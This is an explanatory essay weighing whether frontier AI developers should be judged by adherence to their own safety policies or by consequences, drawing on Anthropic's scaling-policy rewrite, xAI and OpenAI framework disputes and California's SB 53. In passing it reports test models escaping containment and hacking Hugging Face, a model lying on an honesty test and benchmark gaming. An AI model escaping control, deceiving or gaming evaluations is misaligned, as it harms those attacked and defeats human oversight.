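# Judging AI developers by consistency with their principles or by consequences

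## Four standards for judging an AI developer

The companies that build the most capable AI models, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, publish policies for preventing those models from causing severe harm. Outsiders judge the companies partly by whether they follow these policies and partly by how their work affects the world. These two ways of judging often lead to the same verdict, but sometimes they conflict over a single act.

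Suppose a developer promises to stop work on a model whenever it cannot make the model safe enough, then withdraws the promise because it now thinks stopping would let less careful rivals take the lead and leave everyone worse off. An observer who judges by principle will object that the company went back on its word, while one who judges by consequences may well approve if the company is right about its rivals. Anthropic made roughly this move in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says that if one developer paused while others pressed on, this "could result in a world that is less safe". The policy researchers Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, came round to the change after a negative first reaction. The blogger Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, was glad that the company had been open about the change but still counted it as a broken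 promise that people had relied on.

### Who is judging, and how much they can see

Regulators, lawmakers, journalists, customers, insurers, investors and nonprofits all judge AI developers. According to Stanford University (2025), when Google was slow to publish the model card and technical report for Gemini 2.5, British lawmakers took up the matter because the company had publicly committed to releasing them. These documents describe a model and how its maker tested it. People deciding whether to work for a developer have a stake too. The governance researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, whom Mowshowitz quotes, said that Anthropic had used its safety commitments to recruit people who worry about AI risk. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, granted that the commitments had played some role.

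None of these people can see very much. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that most outside assessments rely on public information and on products that anyone can use. When a developer gives an assessor more access, it usually does so under a private contract, and it can influence the timing, the scope and what the assessor publishes. Developers may also be disclosing less to the public. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a yearly comparison of how much developers disclose, the average score was 40 out of 100, down from 58 the year before. However, the index changed its criteria that year, as Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* notes, so it is hard to say how much of the fall is real.

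METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, has had more access to AI developers than most outside groups. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in the pilot study behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers the risks from AI agents that the companies use internally. But the terms of access vary. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, by the METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), is based only on the company's own internal report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication, though it redacted nothing. The evaluators had much wider access for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They could share their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it did not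 want to help other developers speed up. Readers of that assessment therefore have to trust METR's judgment instead of Anthropic's, which is probably an improvement, but they still can't check the redacted evidence themselves.

### Safety frameworks

Outsiders can hold a developer to its safety framework more easily than to any other document. The framework is the developer's published policy on how it tests its most capable models for severe dangers and what it will do when it finds them. The usual dangers are help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research.

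Most frameworks rely on conditional promises. Anthropic (2026) says its original policy called for stricter safeguards if a model passed a certain level of capability. One such level was the ability to significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make chemical or biological weapons. In May 2025 Anthropic activated the safeguards for that level, which include automatic filters on what users ask and what the model answers. It did so as a precaution, without being sure that its models had reached that level.

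METR proposed the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first framework that September. OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within months. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies each agreed to publish one. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts eleven companies besides Anthropic that had published a framework by December 2025: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six others, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, that had made the Seoul pledge but not yet published a framework.

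All twelve documents describe safeguards on released models, but METR found conditions for halting a release in only nine and for halting development in eight. Many of the measures are voluntary, and *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) cites a study which found that companies had kept earlier voluntary commitments unevenly. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, so a company that breaks its own policy may also be breaking the law. However, the company still writes the policy, and all twelve frameworks allow for updates. Anthropic put version 3.0 of its policy into effect on 24 February 2026 and had reached version 3.3 by 26 May.

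### The standards defined

Adherence means that a developer follows its own stated policy, as the policy stood when the developer acted. The timing matters because a company can revise its policy several times in a few months. Adherence doesn't measure whether the policy is good, since a developer that promises little can easily keep every promise.

Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happens with a developer in the field and what would have happened without it. If rivals would have built much the same model a month later, the developer changed little by building it, for good or ill.

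Observers can also look at race dynamics, meaning how each developer's speed and caution affect those of its rivals. A developer does well by this standard if rivals copy its safeguards, and badly if its releases push them to cut their testing short.

Realized harm is damage that has already occurred and that someone can trace, at least in part, to a developer's system.

Adherence is a standard of principle, while the other three concern consequences. Strictly speaking, race dynamics are part of counterfactual impact, because a developer that makes its rivals hurry has made a difference to the world. The two are still worth separating because the evidence differs. Observers can see how rivals respond to a release, but not what would have happened if the developer had never existed.

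The simplest way to see principle and consequence come apart is to set adherence against realized harm. The examples here are invented.

| | No harm follows | Harm follows |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy kept** | A developer runs every test in its framework, finds nothing alarming and releases the model. Nothing goes wrong. | A developer runs every test in its framework and releases the model. Fraudsters use it for a scam that the framework never covered, and thousands of people lose their savings. |
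| **Policy broken** | A developer has promised outside testing before each release. It skips the testing to beat a rival by two weeks. The model turns out to be harmless. | A developer skips a security upgrade that it had promised. Thieves copy the model and use it to shut down hospitals. |

Judging by adherence or by realized harm leads to the same verdict on the developer that kept its policy and hurt no one, and on the one that left its model open to thieves. The two standards conflict in the other two cases. The developer whose model the fraudsters used did everything it had said it would do, so it meets the standard of adherence, but it fails on realized harm because the fraud had thousands of victims. The developer that skipped outside testing harmed no one, but it did not know that its model was harmless when it released it. An observer who excuses that release because the model proved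 harmless, but would have condemned it if the model had proved dangerous, shows outcome bias, which means judging the same decision more harshly when it happens to turn out badly.

The standards of consequence can also conflict. If a rival notices the skipped testing and drops its own, the release has done damage through its effect on the race between developers, though nobody has been hurt yet. If the fraudsters could have used another company's model just as easily, the realized harm is large but the counterfactual impact is close to zero.

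*Why Imperfect Actors Still Move Technology Forward*, from the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, has a similar grid but uses the company's intent in place of its policy. It classifies Anthropic's request for rules on military use of its models as "constructive pragmatism", meaning partly self-interested but still useful. Outsiders can compare a published policy with a company's visible actions, but they have to guess at its intent.

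### What a judgment is for

People who disagree about a developer may be judging it for different purposes. A court or a reporter may want to assign blame for something that has happened. An insurer or a job seeker mostly wants to predict how the company will behave. A regulator deciding what to reward and punish is setting incentives for every developer, including those that have done nothing wrong so far. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that people's views of the company depend on which parts they care about most and what they think would be sufficient. Their views surely also depend on why they are judging it.

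A standard can suit one of these purposes and fail another. Realized harm suits blame, since there is a victim and a cause to trace. It is a weaker guide to the future, because a careless developer can be lucky for years. A job seeker deciding whether to make a company a little stronger ought to care about counterfactual impact. That standard is poorly suited to blame, because "someone else would have done it" is a poor defense.

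Adherence is also a good standard for assigning blame, because the company wrote the commitments itself. But it can create bad incentives. If outsiders punish every broken promise and ignore promises never made, a sensible company will promise less. It may also avoid finding out that a promise has come due. Williams and Freund recount that Anthropic gave a reason of this kind for rewriting its policy. It said it had an incentive not to declare that it had reached a higher threshold, because reaching one would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause.

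The Takshashila Institution advises governments to stop treating companies as if they were on trial and to shape their incentives instead. This is reasonable advice for a government planning its AI policy, but someone who has lost money or a relative because of a model may be right to want the company put on trial.

### Duties and consequences

This resembles an old dispute in moral philosophy. In duty-based (deontological) ethics, some acts, such as breaking a promise, are wrong at least partly in themselves, and good results do not automatically excuse them. A consequentialist judges acts by their results. 1a3orn, a commenter whom Mowshowitz quotes, noticed that objections to Anthropic's change leaned toward the language of broken promises and duties, while defenses leaned toward that of the greater good.

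The match with the philosophers' dispute is loose, though, because that dispute is about what makes an act right. An outside observer must also decide how to treat a developer that has already acted, and whose reasons and results are mostly hidden. A consequentialist can have good reason to judge the developer by whether it kept to its principles, because people plan around promises. If developers can break promises without penalty, people will rely less on the next one, and rivals will find it harder to agree on anything that requires trust, such as slowing down together.

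Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, thought the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it. He also thought that people should hold the company accountable for breaking its promise, and that the consequentialist case for doing so is not hard to explain. These views are compatible because people can agree with a decision and still hold the company accountable for the promise it broke. According to Mowshowitz, essentially none of the critics wanted Anthropic to keep its commitments purely because it had made them, if that meant a pause that made no sense.

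People who believe in duties also don't have to judge a company by its adherence to its own framework. If there is a duty not to put strangers in serious danger, it binds a developer even if the developer's framework doesn't mention it.

### Four tests for a standard

A standard is of little use to outsiders who cannot observe what it measures. Cotra (2026), who works with METR, thinks companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too high-level and imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove cleanly (*Evidence about risk should be transparent*). Defining a threshold does not fully solve this problem. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), evaluators saw a private version of that report and much other non-public data. They agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible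 that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Readers of the public version have less evidence, so they are unlikely to reach a firmer conclusion about the threshold.

Another test is whether a developer can game the standard by looking better without behaving better. A developer can do this by making vague promises, since it is hard to catch anyone breaking them. High scores can also mislead. Cotra notes that companies report results on alignment benchmarks, which are meant to show whether a model behaves as its makers intend, but that it is hard to tell whether training just taught the models to game them.

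The frameworks are mainly aimed at rare catastrophes, and a clean record is weak evidence about the risk of those. Suppose a risky developer has a 1 in 100 chance of catastrophe each year and a safer one has a 1 in 1,000 chance. The risky developer has a 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%, chance of avoiding catastrophe for ten years, and the safer one has a 0.999¹⁰, or about 99%, chance. If an observer initially thinks a company is equally likely to be either kind, ten clean years should raise the observer's probability that it is the safer kind from 50% to only about 52%. Near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not, are more common and so can provide more evidence, if outsiders hear about them.

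The remaining test is predictive validity, or how well a measure taken now forecasts later conduct. Checking it requires scores from one period, a record of conduct from a later one, and enough companies to tell a pattern from chance. The oldest framework dates only from 2023, and twelve companies is a small sample. Scorecards such as the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index already grade developers against each other, but only comparing those grades with the companies' later conduct can show whether a good grade predicts good conduct.

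## Keeping to stated policy

Adherence is hard to judge, even though comparing a company's policy with its actions seems easier than applying the other three standards. The policy may be vague, the company may have rewritten it the week before, and much of what the company did will have happened out of sight. People also mean different things when they call a developer inconsistent.

### Three kinds of consistency

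Critics sometimes accuse a company of acting against the current text of its policy. In August 2025 xAI published a safety framework that ruled out deploying any model found to lie more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. One week later it released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, that lied 71.9% of the time on the test. Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that xAI said the threshold didn't apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog that has accused several developers of breaking their own policies, so this is a critic's account. But xAI's defense, as Gallagher reports it, doesn't dispute the score.

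A company can also be inconsistent over time by changing its policy. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that OpenAI updated its Preparedness Framework, the voluntary policy under which it tests for severe risks, right before it released its o3 model in April 2025. Anthropic also changed its policy in February 2026, when it dropped its promise to pause. Not every update weakens a policy, and rules from 2023 shouldn't govern the models of 2026. But if a company rewrote its rules before every release, it could follow them perfectly and outsiders still couldn't rely on them.

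A company's public statements can also be compared with its lobbying and commercial conduct. OpenAI opposed California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the state's law on safety frameworks, before it passed. In August 2026 OpenAI became the first major developer to ask the state to change the law, and it asked for stronger requirements. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, reports that the changes would require developers to monitor models for serious incidents while still training or evaluating them, and to strengthen cybersecurity throughout development. In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing had escaped from their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

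This is a reversal, but a company is not being hypocritical when it changes its mind after its own models hack someone. The request is harder to reconcile with OpenAI's June proposal for a federal system of regulation that would displace state AI laws. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) warned that if Congress displaced the state laws before building the federal system, there could be a period with no working rules. OpenAI may sincerely want a strong state law now and a strong federal one eventually. Its lobbyists' actions when those goals conflict are a better test than either announcement, but outsiders see little of them.

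Commercial conduct is also hard to judge. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called for government help in coordinating an international treaty with China to slow AI development. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra the same month. Calling for everyone to slow down is not a promise to slow down alone, so the release does not contradict his position, though it may look bad.

### Breaches, revisions and disputes over wording

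Critics of AI companies often use "broke its promise" to describe three different situations. In a breach, the company didn't do something its policy required at the time. In a weakening revision, the company changed its policy to require less, then did what the new version allowed. In a dispute over wording, the two sides mostly agree about what the company did but disagree about what the policy required.

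A company that weakens its policy before acting has failed to keep its commitments stable, but it has not breached the policy. The sensible response is to ask why the company made the change and how much notice it gave. A breach calls for a remedy or a penalty. A dispute over wording mainly raises the question of who gets to decide, and Gallagher notes that no independent body exists to settle such a dispute before a company releases a model.

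Real cases don't always fit one of these descriptions, because outsiders may not know the facts. Google has committed to new evaluations whenever an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026 it released an updated version of Deep Think, a reasoning mode for its Gemini 3 model. The update scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. When the Midas Project asked about new risk evaluations, Google answered that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. It later added that it had done further safety evaluations before the launch. A week after the release, Google brought out Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, and the Midas Project suspects that Deep Think was already running on this new model. Google may have kept its promise to evaluate if it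 ran the further evaluations, but it published nothing at the time, so nobody outside the company can tell whether it kept that promise.

### Scoring the White House commitments

The first comprehensive attempt to measure whether AI companies keep their promises examined voluntary commitments they made to the White House. Fifteen companies made eight such commitments in 2023, and Apple signed in 2024. Among other things, the companies promised to test their models by attacking them (red-teaming), share information about risks, protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), reward outsiders who report flaws, and mark AI-made images and audio.

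Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each an excerpt from the original wording. For example, they split the commitment on societal risks into four questions: whether the company empowers its trust and safety teams, advances AI safety research, advances privacy and protects children. Two of the researchers separately scored all 16 companies on every indicator, justifying each score with a source and a quotation. They used only what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. A company got the point if this material showed that it had done what the indicator described.

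The two scorers agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or about 76%, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. They attributed much of the disagreement to vague promises. If two careful people with the same rubric differ on a quarter of the scores, a company and its critics will surely differ on some too.

OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points, or 83%. Anthropic got 80%, Google 77% and Microsoft 73%. The average was 53%. Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cutoff, while the others had signed at least 15 months before.

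The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. The paper gives the average as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. The lower figure fits the scores it reports for individual companies. Three companies met two of the three indicators, so the other two that scored above zero can have met only one each. That makes 8 points out of a possible 48, or about 17%. The companies did next worst on rewarding outsiders for reporting flaws, averaging 34%.

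A company that scored zero on a commitment may still have kept it. Only one of the eight commitments included a promise to report publicly, so a company could have kept the other seven without saying so. It may even have had a good reason for silence, since a detailed account of how it guards its weights could help a thief. Some of the companies barely develop models, so a promise about weights made little sense for them. The scores measure documented adherence, which depends partly on how much a company chooses to publish.

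The scores can also overstate how well companies did. The companies averaged 92% on marking AI-made content, but many got full credit because they make no image or audio models and so had nothing to mark. The eight that do make them averaged 84%. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for steps in the right direction even when a company was doing something contradictory. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organizations, although its message encryption hides child sexual exploitation from anyone trying to detect it. All 16 companies got the point for reporting what their models can do, which they have strong commercial reasons to do anyway.

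### How California made adherence a legal duty

The White House commitments had no penalties and no mechanism for checking whether anyone kept them. SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, has both, though the checking is still thin. It works like this:

1. The law's main duties fall on large AI companies, which Fortune (2026) describes as those with $500 million or more in annual revenue.
2. Each company must publish a safety framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, meaning roughly those of an incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.
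3. The company chooses what goes into the framework, including its thresholds and safeguards.
4. It must then follow the framework, and it must not make misleading statements about whether it is doing so.
5. If it breaks these rules, it faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity.

Unusually, the state enforces rules it didn't write. Ziosi and colleagues (2026) defend this approach in *Trust but Verify*. They argue that companies hold much of the technical expertise, and that AI changes so fast that lawmakers who act early risk locking in bad rules, while those who wait leave the public exposed. So the state trusts companies to design their own safeguards, makes them disclose the evidence, and gives public bodies the power to verify it. SB 53 has already inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois, but California still has to settle some basic matters, such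 as how detailed a framework must be.

The law does much more to make companies follow their frameworks than to stop them from changing those frameworks. A company can still weaken its framework and then follow the weaker version. OpenAI commits to publishing material changes to its legal framework, with its reasons, within 30 days after making them. This helps people studying the framework's history more than people who were relying on the old text.

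The penalty is also small. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company in this group, and Gallagher contrasts the fine with OpenAI's $730 billion valuation. A company would probably worry more about an investigation and the resulting headlines than about the fine.

### The Midas Project's complaints against OpenAI

The Midas Project has twice publicly accused OpenAI of violating SB 53. The February 2026 accusation concerned the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, which was the first model that OpenAI treated as "High" in cybersecurity. OpenAI did this as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model had reached that level, and wrote that it was "activating the associated safeguards".

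Under the Preparedness Framework, a High rating in cybersecurity calls for safeguards against misalignment, meaning a model acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. The Midas Project, a watchdog, said that OpenAI didn't appear to have put these safeguards in place before releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the company called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it needed the extra safeguards only if a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. OpenAI said its tests and internal experts had found no such autonomy in the model, but admitted that it had no definitive way to measure this and was relying on substitute tests.

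The Midas Project answered that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for working autonomously. It added that if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and didn't find them ambiguous. Neither did Mowshowitz or the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler.

This is a dispute over wording, and OpenAI's position has a weakness. The company published its clarification in the safety report released with the model, so nobody outside could have known of the narrower reading in advance. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that drafted it, and that seems a fair rule here too, since OpenAI wrote the framework. But if critics always hold a company to the strictest reading of its policy, its lawyers will make the next version much less specific.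 The argument continued after February. Following the Hugging Face hack, experts told Fortune (2026) that they doubted whether OpenAI had properly implemented its misalignment safeguards for models used on a large scale inside the company.

The September complaint involves a different document, the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI published in May 2026 to meet its obligations under SB 53. The framework covers four categories of risk: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation, and loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. OpenAI defined three risk tiers for each category except harmful manipulation, where it called its approach exploratory. It then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September, without publishing a tier for any of them in any category. Forlini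 (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that the Midas Project alleged at least three violations of the law during the year.

OpenAI said it was "confident" in its compliance. It had published evaluations of the new models under the Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach, and had rated Astra "Critical", the highest level, for cyber risk. The Midas Project objected that the framework contains no assessment for loss of control. This omission is awkward because OpenAI's own models had recently escaped from a test.

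OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* gives the company some discretion over using and publishing risk tiers. OpenAI writes there that it uses the tiers "where appropriate and practicable", and that most of the tiers for loss of control are still exploratory. It promises to publish details of its assessments when a model launches, but not specifically to publish a tier. But it also writes that it currently estimates the severity and probability of harm from loss of control, and that it reviews the tiers for every category when deciding whether to accept the remaining risk. So either OpenAI had results for Astra that it could have published, or it didn't follow its own stated process, which would be a more serious problem than not publishing a tier.

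So the missing tiers, like a zero in the White House study, don't prove that OpenAI skipped the work. But the omission counts for more than a zero does, because OpenAI had said it would publish details.

### What the attorney general has done

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has acted against OpenAI, but apparently not on either of these complaints. In February his office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating. At the end of September it subpoenaed the company as part of a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident. The announcement, the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), adds that the office was monitoring the AI industry's compliance with state law more broadly.

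Bonta sued on 16 November. The first page of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws but not SB 53. One likely reason is that, as Constantin reports, the hack fell outside that law's disclosure and enforcement rules. Neither Midas complaint appears to have led to a penalty under SB 53, so the meaning of a developer's duty to follow its own framework remains untested.

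The suit is nevertheless partly about consistency, in a broader sense than SB 53 covers. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, but that it ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the hack that its AI agents had escaped. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that he calls the company's safety promises deceptive and wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them. He also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling state investigations, according to *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026).

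OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. It also pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published since the hack. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'* (Barmann, 2026) quotes the company as saying that it takes misalignment seriously and will keep working with the attorney general's office. OpenAI's point about other labs is reasonable as a comment on the danger of the technology, but it doesn't answer the charge of deception, which depends on what OpenAI told people about its own testing.

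### A legal framework beside a voluntary one

OpenAI and Anthropic each now have two safety frameworks. OpenAI's two overlap, but they differ in ways that matter for checking whether the company follows them. The voluntary one is the *Preparedness Framework*.

| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| **Standing** | Voluntary | OpenAI's official framework under SB 53, and a public summary of its framework under the European Union's code of practice |
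| **Scale of harm it is aimed at** | Death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Includes any single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage |
| **Loss of control** | No assessment, according to the Midas Project | Three tiers, mostly exploratory |

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework just before SB 53 took effect and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document. Gallagher describes the framework as much thinner than the policy, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them. Because Anthropic had endorsed SB 53, the Midas Project regards this as a gap between the company's words and its conduct.

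Keeping two documents has some merit. OpenAI says the voluntary framework lets it go beyond what the law requires and develop its methods as the science improves.

But the arrangement also leaves some of OpenAI's promises outside the law. In February the Midas Project treated the Preparedness Framework as binding under SB 53. Since May, OpenAI has named a different document as its framework under that law. If the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex happened again today, SB 53 might not apply unless OpenAI had also said something misleading about its compliance. Some of the company's most important promises are voluntary. In a statement on AI policy, OpenAI says that it will slow or stop work on systems that it cannot sufficiently safeguard, "as required per our preparedness framework". Observers who report that a company "follows its safety framework" should therefore specify which framework they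 mean.

### The White House accord as a coming test

In September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX signed a new voluntary accord with the White House that contained four commitments and no dates. In *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, Duball noted in early October that companies were starting work on the framework just as formal investigations of them were increasing.

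The dates came in December, after the companies met with the administration's AI task force. According to *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December* (Stan, 2026), each company has until 31 December 2026 to form an internal team that monitors model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it must have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim to" convene an independent board committee to review compliance.

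Wang and colleagues recommended that future commitments be precise, suited to the companies that make them, and open to public verification. The accord is more precise than its 2023 predecessor, because whether a company has an auditor on 1 January is a yes-or-no question. Announcing a roadmap is necessarily public. The items due in January are easier to meet. Each company can satisfy the requirement for minimum standards by setting them low, and a company that only aims to hold a meeting keeps its word even if the meeting never happens. The accord also sets no deadline for the auditors to finish their work. An observer could easily record all five promises as kept by February and still know very little about whether the models are safer.

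### The problem of trivial promises

The main objection to judging developers by adherence is that the standard rewards a company for promising little. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Nolan that SB 53 sets a low minimum standard, since a company basically only has to adopt a plan of its choice and be honest about it.

Suppose company A makes 20 demanding promises and keeps 16, while company B makes 2 trivial ones and keeps both. B has the better record, 100% to A's 80%, even though A has done 16 difficult things for safety and B has done almost nothing.

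Weighting promises by ambition helps only if the observer compares the total points each company delivered, rather than the share of its promised points. If a demanding promise is worth 5 points and a trivial one 1 point, A delivered 80 points out of 100 and B delivered 2 out of 2. The shares are still 80% and 100%, but A wins by 80 to 2 on totals.

Totals have a flaw too, because they reward a company for making promises recklessly. If company C makes 40 demanding promises and keeps 17, it scores 85 points and beats A, despite breaking more than half of its promises. To prevent this, the observer has to subtract points for each broken promise.

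| | Company A | Company B | Company C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Promises kept** | 16 of 20 demanding | 2 of 2 trivial | 17 of 40 demanding |
| **Share kept** | 80% | 100% | 42.5% |
| **Points for kept promises** | 80 | 2 | 85 |
| **Minus the points for broken promises** | 60 | 2 | −30 |
| **Minus four times those points** | 0 | 2 | −375 |

With a modest deduction, A comes out well ahead, as most people would probably want. With a deduction four times as large, B wins again. In general, if breaking a promise loses *k* times as many points as keeping it earns, a company improves its expected score by making a promise only when its chance of keeping it is greater than *k*/(*k* + 1). For *k* = 1 that is one half, and for *k* = 4 it is four fifths, which is A's record. So the ranking depends on how much worse it is to break a promise than never to have made it, and no formula can settle that. Someone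 who thinks of promises as duties will choose a high *k*, and someone who mainly cares about results will often choose a lower one.

Weighting the promises also requires someone to decide which are demanding, and a promise can be hard for the company to keep without making anyone safer. The total also doesn't show which promises A broke. If the four were its promises to protect its model weights from theft, an observer might reasonably prefer a company that had kept those and broken ten others. And safety frameworks consist largely of conditional promises. If 10 of A's 16 kept promises were about dangers its models don't yet pose, A has kept them only in the sense that a company with no image models has kept a promise to mark its images. Of the 10 promises that have come due, A has kept 6.

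Another option is to stop letting companies choose what outsiders check them against. The White House study in effect did this by holding every company to the same 30 indicators, though some were a poor fit for some companies. Gallagher would go further and follow the model of financial accounting, where a separate nonprofit writes the standards and a federal regulator oversees it. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who has since joined OpenAI, has argued by contrast that leaving the content open is a strength of SB 53, because the technology changes too fast for policymakers to define the best standards.

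Gallagher partly agrees with him, and doesn't want policymakers to write the technical standards either, but worries that independent audits won't help much while companies write them. In Gallagher's view, an auditor who checked whether Anthropic had followed its legal framework would probably find that it had, because Anthropic designed the document to be easy to comply with. The auditors whom the six companies have agreed to hire by 31 December could face the same problem unless someone other than the companies sets the standards.

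## Breaking a promise for the sake of results

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. This weakened its safety framework but did not breach it, because no pause had yet been required. Many critics accept much of Anthropic's argument about less careful rivals. They object more to how firmly it had made the promise and how it treated the people who believed it.

### The promise to pause

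In September 2023, Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sorted models into AI Safety Levels based loosely on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. The company promised, in bold type on the second page, to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build models exceeded its ability to follow the safety procedures for their level.

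In the same document, Anthropic rejected an argument it relied on two and a half years later. In a footnote, it said it would judge a model's danger regardless of what other companies' language models could already do. It wanted to avoid a "race to the bottom" and wrote that a catastrophic risk from other companies' models would not make such a risk from its own models acceptable.

There was one narrow exception. As Williams and Freund recount, Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. In the second version the company widened this into a competitor clause, a provision that lets a developer relax its safeguards if rivals do not apply similar ones. In version 2.2, the last one before the rewrite, the clause worked like this:

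1. Another developer passes one of Anthropic's danger thresholds, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards.
2. This poses a serious risk to the world, so any risk that Anthropic adds is small by comparison.
3. Anthropic may then decide to lower its own required safeguards.
4. If it does, it will acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own models, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to act.

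Anthropic put this clause in a footnote to a passage about how it changes its policy. In the opening summary, it called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. It also specified what stopping would involve. If stopgap measures failed, it would replace a released model with a weaker one, or delete the weights of a model it couldn't secure. It would also pause training any model at least as capable until security was good enough. Williams and Freund correctly conclude that all the commitments were conditional in principle, but someone who read only the summary would have thought Anthropic had promised unconditionally to stop.

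### What version 3.0 changed

| | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| **If safeguards fall short** | Withdraw the model or delete its weights, and pause training of equally capable ones | No general promise to pause |
| **If rivals are less careful** | May lower its safeguards from a high starting level | Starts from a lower level and adds safeguards if rivals do, or if it has a clear lead |
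| **Security against theft by states** | Required for models that could dramatically speed up AI progress | Recommended for the whole industry |
| **Reporting on risk** | Summaries when it releases a model | A full Risk Report every three to six months |

Anthropic lowered none of its existing safeguards, as Williams and Freund stress, and it kept its filters against help with chemical and biological weapons. It also kept the officer responsible for the policy, the anonymous channel for staff to report violations, and a roughly yearly outside check that it follows its own procedures. But it weakened its promises about future models, the models the pause was meant for.

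Some promises to delay remain in an appendix about competitors. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no rival will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer has a significant lead. "Highly capable" means roughly that the model could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. If every rival with such a model can make a similarly strong argument, Anthropic will match their precautions, and delay if it has to. But Anthropic concedes that it often won't know enough to tell whether these conditions hold, so it may seldom have to act on either promise.

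Mowshowitz thinks this reverses the old arrangement. Under the competitor clause, Anthropic could relax only if someone else had crossed a threshold or was about to, but now it is willing to cross one first.

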